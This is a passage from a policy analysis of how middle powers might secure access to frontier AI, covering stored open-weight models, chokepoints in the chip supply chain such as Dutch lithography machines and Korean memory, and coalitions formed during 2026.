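Other developers' progress also makes a stored model cheaper to replace. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, falling to an eighth in two years. If developers keep publishing models, the ministry in Jakarta may soon be able to do K3's work on far fewer than 192 chips. If they stop, the same progress would at least make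 it cheaper for a national programme such as Sarvam's to train a replacement of similar ability, provided it had kept its engineers.

It makes sense for governments to download each strong open model as it appears, since a copy costs almost nothing, but to be more careful about buying hardware for any one model. A modest number of chips, and staff who had practised switching a few important services to a stored model, would have replaced most of what foreign users lost in June. Buying enough chips to run a whole government on K3 would be a bet that nothing better will come along for several years.

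## Bargaining power and coalitions among middle powers on AI

Stored model weights let a government keep an ability it already has. To be sure of getting newer models, it needs something that the United States or China would not want to lose, or partners to build a model with. Several middle powers make parts and machines that American AI companies depend on, but a threat to withhold them would work slowly and do great harm to the country making it. The coalitions that governments have formed since January 2026 share computers and testing methods, but none has pooled its members' bargaining power.

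### What middle powers could withhold

Brookings lists the foreign goods that American technology companies need, among them lithography machines, optics, wafers, chemicals and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Some are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that one supplier can stop everyone else. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Two Korean companies make most of the memory that AI chips use, and Japanese firms dominate the supply of several of the chemicals.

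Other assets give less leverage. The Gulf states' cheap energy matters while a company is choosing where to build a data centre, but much less once it is built. Canada and Australia have minerals, but China refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. In October 2025, Beijing announced sweeping licence rules for rare earths, and three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China postponed the rules for a year, and Washington cut a tariff and postponed an export rule. Control of a chokepoint can therefore win concessions from the United States, at least when the country using it is large enough to withstand retaliation.

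Europe can use access to its market as leverage. Public authorities in the EU spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, works and services, according to Brookings. But a boycott of American AI would deprive European buyers of the better product. Forethought, a research group, instead recommends that middle powers use frontier AI heavily, host data centres and buy shares in the developers, so that the companies lose more if Washington cuts those countries off. But the companies can only lobby Washington, and in June they obeyed it before lobbying.

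### Dutch lithography machines

ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on semiconductors. Chatham House describes them as a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. The Dutch government decides who may buy them, and it has never let ASML sell one to China, largely because Washington asked it not to.

To use the same power against the United States, The Hague would have to refuse licences for Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes most of the chips that American AI developers use. It might also have to refuse them for South Korea, where the memory makers use the machines. The refusals would first hurt countries that a coalition might want as members.

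A Dutch ban on new ASML machines would take a year or more to matter, because TSMC would keep using the ones it has and a new machine needs months of installation and testing before it adds to output. Stopping repairs and spare parts would work faster, probably within weeks or months, because ASML's engineers help keep the machines running. Even then, the chips already in American data centres would keep working, so a Dutch order could not cut users off in an evening, as Lutnick's did.

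Washington could also respond quickly by banning exports of the light source for these machines, which ASML makes in San Diego. Without that part, ASML could not finish a machine for any customer. Its 2025 sales were more than 30 billion euros, equal to nearly 3 per cent of Dutch national income, although part of that money goes to foreign suppliers.

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Within days China retaliated by stopping exports of the simple chips that Nexperia packages in China, and within weeks carmakers were warning that they would have to halt production. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

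### South Korean memory

An AI processor can work only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers mount stacks of very fast memory beside it in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung make roughly four-fifths of the world's supply of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

South Korea could block memory shipments to Taiwan, where TSMC joins memory to processors, by requiring a licence for each one and granting none. Chipmakers hold some stock, so the output of finished AI chips might stay steady for a month or two before falling to about a fifth of its old level, the share that Micron's memory could support. If an American developer had planned to double its computing power in a year, six months at that reduced level would leave it with nearly a quarter less than planned, but no less than it had at the start.

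That would hurt sooner than a Dutch ban on new machines, but South Korea has more to lose than the Netherlands. Its own AI projects run on Nvidia chips, so it would be cutting off its own supply. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China that need American permission to bring in equipment, and American troops help to defend South Korea. In 2025 Seoul promised to invest $350 billion in the United States to get the tariff on most of its exports down to 15 per cent, which shows how much it will pay to avoid a trade dispute.

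Customers would also look for other suppliers, and some would not come back. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean chip production never stopped. The companies found other sources, the Korean government paid for local substitutes, and Japan lifted the controls in March 2023 after its firms had lost sales. This is the closest precedent for a middle power using a chokepoint in the chip industry, and the target was another middle power.

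Memory chips resemble the oil of 1973 more closely than lithography machines do. Chipmakers need new memory for every AI chip, and a partial cut in supply would raise its price, as OPEC's cuts did for oil, so exporters could earn more from selling less. But motorists had to keep replacing the oil they burned, while an AI chip runs for years, so a memory shortage would slow the growth of American computing power without interrupting existing services.

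Brookings advises against using these supplies as "instruments of pressure", because that would invite a confrontation. It hopes that mutual dependence will make both sides more careful. There is little sign of this so far. Lutnick's order made no exception for Dutch or Korean users, although their countries supply the industry he was regulating. Officials drafting such an order have little reason to consider a country's supplies unless its government has told Washington what it would withhold and when.

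### Where leverage would matter most

The value of a chokepoint depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy sorts the possibilities by two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If the best AI is only slightly better than what is easily available, a country can download or cheaply buy a model that is nearly as good. Washington then gains little by refusing access, so leverage over Washington is of little use, and the countries that do well are the ones that put AI to use. They have time to learn how if progress is slow, but if it is fast, their companies and ministries have to change quickly or lose ground to those that do.

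A large premium gives the United States something worth withholding. In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build systems that nobody else can copy, and American security agencies press for limits on who may use them. Winter-Levy thinks the best bet for some middle powers would then be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Such positions are valuable in almost every future he considers, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most.

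Progress in 2026 has been fast, but the premium is harder to judge while developers hold back their strongest models. If they kept those models for their own use, something like Chokepoint World could arrive without any order from Washington. Threats against the American government would then not target the developers, who would be making the decision.

Few countries can acquire a chokepoint in time to use it. Winter-Levy cites Taiwan's investment in chips, which began in the early 1980s, as a bet that paid off. Countries without a chokepoint would need partners that have one.

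### Carney's call and the Canada-EU summit

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known appeal for such partnerships at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* quotes his view that the world order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition". He wanted coalitions for particular issues, rather than a single bloc, among "partners who share enough common ground to act together", according to William Hague's website (2026).

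Canada began with small agreements. In February it set up a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) describes the alliance as a platform for practical cooperation to reduce dependence on others. In March Norway agreed to explore taking part (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026), a promise that commits it to little. In April the *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) named frontier models as one possible area for collaboration.

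The summit between Canada and the EU in Montreal on 30 October had a firmer result. Canada joined EuroHPC, the European programme that shares supercomputers, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the type in Britain's Isambard-AI. By the same calculation that gave eighteen months for Isambard, JUPITER would need about four months to train a model at the Californian threshold if nobody else used it. But Canadians will share it with researchers across Europe.

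In their joint statement (2026), Canada and the EU also promise to work on cloud services, computing, data and models. They still have to decide what it will mean for Canada to become the EU's first "associate member". McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, reports that Canada is also taking a stake in Cohere, which is in effect acquiring the German developer Aleph Alpha. The merger may bind the Canadian and German AI industries more tightly than the alliance does, because it would be harder to undo.

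All this gives Canadians more computers to use, but it does not oblige the EU to help if Washington cuts Canada off from American models, or oblige Canada to help the EU.

### British coordination and the Paris declaration

Britain has offered to organise middle powers around testing, where it has the most to contribute. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she also said this would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, proposes that Britain and Canada deploy AI together because neither has the scale to do it well alone.

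The widest agreement of this kind came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined them, as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows. That list also included nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Germany, India and South Korea did not appear on it, nor did Google or Meta.

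The governments promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish results in a standard format. Developers promised to support outside testing where appropriate and to build shutdown mechanisms into their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

It also doesn't cover who may use the models. A British tester would benefit from the developers' promise, but in September the White House got the same developers to stop sending models to the British institute just by asking. Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China are members there, unlike in Paris.

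### A jointly built frontier model

An essay on the OECD's AI website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, argues for building a frontier model together. It compares training a model to writing a book, a large effort made only once, and running the model to printing copies. Governments could therefore share the cost of training and then each run the model at home. They could also keep sensitive data at home through federated learning, in which each country's computers train on its own data and send only the changes to the model back to a central computer, which combines them.

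This arrangement would address the worry that Tarapur raised. Every member would hold its own copy of the weights, so no member could cut another off from a finished model. A member that quarrelled with the rest would lose access only to the next model.

The essay's cost estimates are less convincing. It estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. Ten governments splitting a $2 billion training run would pay $200 million each, less than Isambard cost. But Leicht's estimate for matching the leaders was $500 billion over four years, or $12.5 billion a year for each of ten governments. Most of the difference arises because the smaller figure covers a single training run, while Leicht's covers keeping up with the leaders year after year. Only keeping up would give members an alternative to American models.

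According to the essay, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This includes people like a Canadian who has spent a decade in San Francisco, so it measures how many researchers a middle-power project could try to recruit. The project would have to offer Californian salaries to attract those working in California.

Europe has the largest plans for shared computers. At a meeting in Dublin on 13 November, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, expected to raise about 30 billion euros for seven large data centres called gigafactories. She put the cost of Europe's wider technological independence at no less than 500 billion euros and promised a financing proposal for the next meeting, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). At Leicht's price per installed chip, 30 billion euros would buy about 330,000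 chips, a ninth of what he thought a frontier project would need. Brookings expects the first sites to open around mid-2028.

Brookings would start smaller, with models for robots and factories, where American companies are less entrenched. It suggests building on Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors. Governments would promise in advance to buy the results, and only contributors could use the shared computers. It contrasts Airbus, which had a balance sheet and orders from airlines, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American providers. Even this plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that European and national funds can now supply only tens of billions. Noetra also plans to run on about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, an American company.

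A far more modest model, Apertus, already exists. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, with text in more than a thousand languages. They published the weights, the training code and the means of rebuilding the training data, so engineers elsewhere can study how to make such a model as well as run one. That is closer to technology transfer than anything Moonshot releases with K3. Apertus has no members, and other governments can use it without paying or making any commitment, which is generous but leaves Switzerland to pay for the next version.

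### Summits, the United Nations and the two great powers

Developing countries have taken AI to the United Nations, as they once did with technology licences. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue's only formal product is a summary by its chairs. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. That month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI capacity. Like the science fund of 1979, it would depend on voluntary donations.

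India held a larger gathering in New Delhi the same month. Nearly ninety countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration on sharing the benefits of AI. The American delegation said at the summit that it rejected global governance of AI. During the summit, India also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips, computing and models.

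Pax Silica had 24 signatories by September, according to Brookings, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. France at first opposed the EU's entry, but the EU joined in late June, about two weeks after Lutnick's order cut off European users. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 members.

Washington may want to make its partners choose. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that would tell countries they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not establish whether officials would send it. The most likely target is the Chinese organisation, but the draft does not name China, and the same wording could cover a coalition of middle powers with no ties to Beijing.

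| Arrangement | Members | What members have agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Technology Alliance | Canada and Germany, with Norway exploring entry | To coordinate on AI capacity and dependence |
| Canada-EU Alliance for the Future | Canada and the EU | Shared use of European supercomputers; joint work on cloud services, data and models |
| Paris declaration | Nine governments and nine companies by 10 November | Common testing methods, published results and incident reports |
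| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | To talk once a year |
| New Delhi declaration | Nearly ninety countries and organisations | Voluntary principles |
| Chinese cooperation organisation | 29 founding members | Membership, which has not stopped Kazakhstan from also signing Pax Silica |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Cooperation on secure supply chains, perhaps to the exclusion of rival initiatives |

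None of these arrangements obliges a member to help another that loses access to AI, and only Pax Silica might bar its members from joining other arrangements.

### Shared ideas and separate deals

The political scientist Barnaby Dye doubts that middle powers can go much further. In *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good* (2026), he argues that two things held the Non-Aligned Movement together. Its members had a strategic interest in combining because each was weak alone. Most also had a colonial past, which gave very different governments some shared convictions about sovereignty, self-reliance and solidarity.

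In Dye's view, today's middle powers have a common interest but lack common convictions. They include former colonies and the countries that colonised them. Europeans treat Russia as a threat to their existence, while India and South Africa hold military exercises with it. Europeans tend to trust treaties, which many governments in the global South regard as a way of constraining them. France, Britain, India and Brazil do not like to call themselves middle powers. Dye accepts that the group is much richer than the Non-Aligned Movement was and expects cooperation on trade and some technologies, but he doubts that it could agree on rules for AI.

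Shared convictions kept developing countries making the same demand for two decades, but did not give them anything to withhold in negotiations. The Group of 77 held to its convictions through ten years of talks on the technology code and still did not get the code it wanted. The Brazil-India group at GATT broke up because of tariffs and mistrust, although its members agreed about patents.

Dye's argument is stronger here because today's governments lack a common demand. Canada wants assured access and European partners, India wants home-grown capability, and the Emirates want chips. Any proposal that combined these demands would become the kind of unwieldy package that Rothstein described at UNCTAD.

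Gideon Rachman writes in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea together have enough capital, talent, factories and customers to keep some freedom of choice. The two views are compatible, because Brookings describes what these countries could do if they pooled their resources and also lists the national rivalries that have stopped them.

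Governments' behaviour so far supports the sceptics. The Emirates negotiated alone for their American chips. In November 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 chips for Humain, a Saudi state company, the same number as for the Emirates. South Korea arranged in October 2025 to receive about 260,000 chips from Nvidia. Singapore hedged without help from other middle powers. Its national AI programme rebuilt one of its models for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025, and the next month Singapore signed the newly opened Pax Silica declaration.

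No coalition had asked its members to refrain from these deals, and Carney's idea was to cooperate issue by issue, so the deals broke no promise. But they do weaken any future threat. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control the strongest chokepoints, and all three are allies of the United States that depend on it for their defence. The governments keenest on independence from Washington mostly control weaker ones. The Group of 77 had a similar difficulty with the oil exporters.

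Separate deals are not secure either. *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) argues that the November 2026 chip rules still leave significant loopholes. If Washington agrees, Gulf governments may have to accept new conditions on chips they thought they had secured, and they will have to bargain alone again.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Developing countries in the Cold War often got better terms by using one side's offer to bargain with the other. India, for example, used a Soviet offer of fuel for its Tarapur nuclear plant to bargain with the United States. Middle powers can do the same with AI only while Washington and Beijing compete for them.

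In September 2026, *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* (Palmer, 2026) predicted that the two leaders would find no common ground because they had fundamentally different ideas about the technology. After they met that month, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. They met again in Shenzhen in November, with Vladimir Putin also there. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", Catherine Thorbecke reported, but he gave no details.

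Commentators compared the Shenzhen summit to Yalta, where the American, Soviet and British leaders settled much of Europe's fate in 1945. Gardels (2026) saw "a world made safe for spheres of influence" in *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*. The historian Margaret MacMillan rejects the comparison in an interview, *Pourquoi Shenzhen ce n’est pas un second Yalta* (Puel, 2026). Rachman thought the summit settled nothing significant.

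The evidence on AI supports Rachman. American and Chinese officials were still recruiting members for rival organisations in the second half of the year, and Beijing's draft export controls would leave most Chinese AI available abroad. A middle power can still use the option of buying a Chinese model to negotiate a better price from an American company.

Middle powers' room to bargain between Washington and Beijing could shrink in two ways. The draft State Department letter would make each country pick a side while the rivalry continues. A US-China agreement on guardrails might instead end part of the rivalry. If both governments decided that strong open-weight models were too dangerous to publish, middle powers would lose their best fallback, probably without being consulted. Neither government has announced such a plan, but both have reasons to consider one as open models get better at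 hacking.

### Shared risk as leverage

China and India won the ozone fund because rich countries could not protect the ozone layer without them. Some dangers of AI also cross borders, since criminals who use AI to attack a hospital or make a pathogen can work from anywhere.

Middle powers have less bargaining power over AI than the ozone treaty's outsiders had. The most dangerous models come from the United States and China, so a middle power that stayed out of an agreement would add little to the risk. Countries outside the ozone treaty could threaten to make cheap refrigerators, which they already wanted to do. Nobody would believe a government that threatened not to report AI incidents or prosecute hackers, because that would mostly harm its own people.

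Open-weight models are a more promising source of bargaining power. France has Mistral, South Korea has its national teams, and many countries have data centres that could host any published model. These countries want open models for ordinary reasons, just as India wanted refrigerators when the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs. If the United States and China agreed to stop publishing their strongest models, French and Korean developers could carry on and would soon have the best open models. The two great powers would then need France and South Korea to consent for the limits to work. A middle power could reasonably ask for assured access to closed models in return for limits on open ones, much as China and India asked for money and technology in return for joining the protocol.

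Two things limit this leverage. French and Korean models trail the frontier, so Washington might tolerate them for some time. Washington could also respond by withholding chips. France and South Korea train their models on Nvidia chips, so they could not hold out as India did over the ozone treaty.

A disaster might change middle powers' bargaining position. Chatham House (2026) argues that international coordination on AI is nearly impossible at present, and that states and companies should work out now how they would pursue it after an AI-driven crisis. Governments cooperated on nuclear safety after Chernobyl. After an AI crisis, Washington might want foreign testers, incident reports and limits on open models badly enough to offer something in return. It might equally cut off all foreign access to its strongest models, as it did in June.
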